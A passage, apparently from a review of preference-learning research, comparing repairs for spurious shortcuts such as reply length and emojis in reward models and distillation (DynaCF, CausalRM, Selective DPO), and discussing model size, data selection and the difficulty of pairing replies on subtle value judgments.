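DynaCF is the only repair whose experiments compare repaired and unrepaired models at two sizes within one model family. The students in preference-aligned distillation also had unrepaired baselines, but they came from three different families, so differences between them can't be attributed to size. CausalRM's accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems rose from 51.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 63.5% at 72 billion, but without unrepaired models at those sizes, the increase doesn't show whether small models need the repair more.

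Changing the selection of data, by dropping difficult pairs as Selective DPO does or by drawing replies from more varied generators, can be done without first identifying the shortcut. Preference-aligned distillation can too, but it passes on any bias in the teacher's scores. Adding more pairs from the same source is not a reliable remedy. Moya and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simplified class of policies, reliance on a spurious feature persists even with unlimited data. Under the compression account, by contrast, the model eventually adopts the intended rule. The results probably differ because the policies in the proof can combine the spurious feature with the intended one instead of choosing between them.

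Repairs that rely on a named shortcut are hardest to apply to subtle value judgments. Removing emojis from a reply leaves its advice intact, so the two versions can easily be paired as a tie. To make a similar pair for length from the replies about the grieving friend, someone would have to shorten the 110-word reply without losing any of its attention to her fear of being a burden. If some were lost, training on the pair as a tie would teach the student that this attention doesn't matter.
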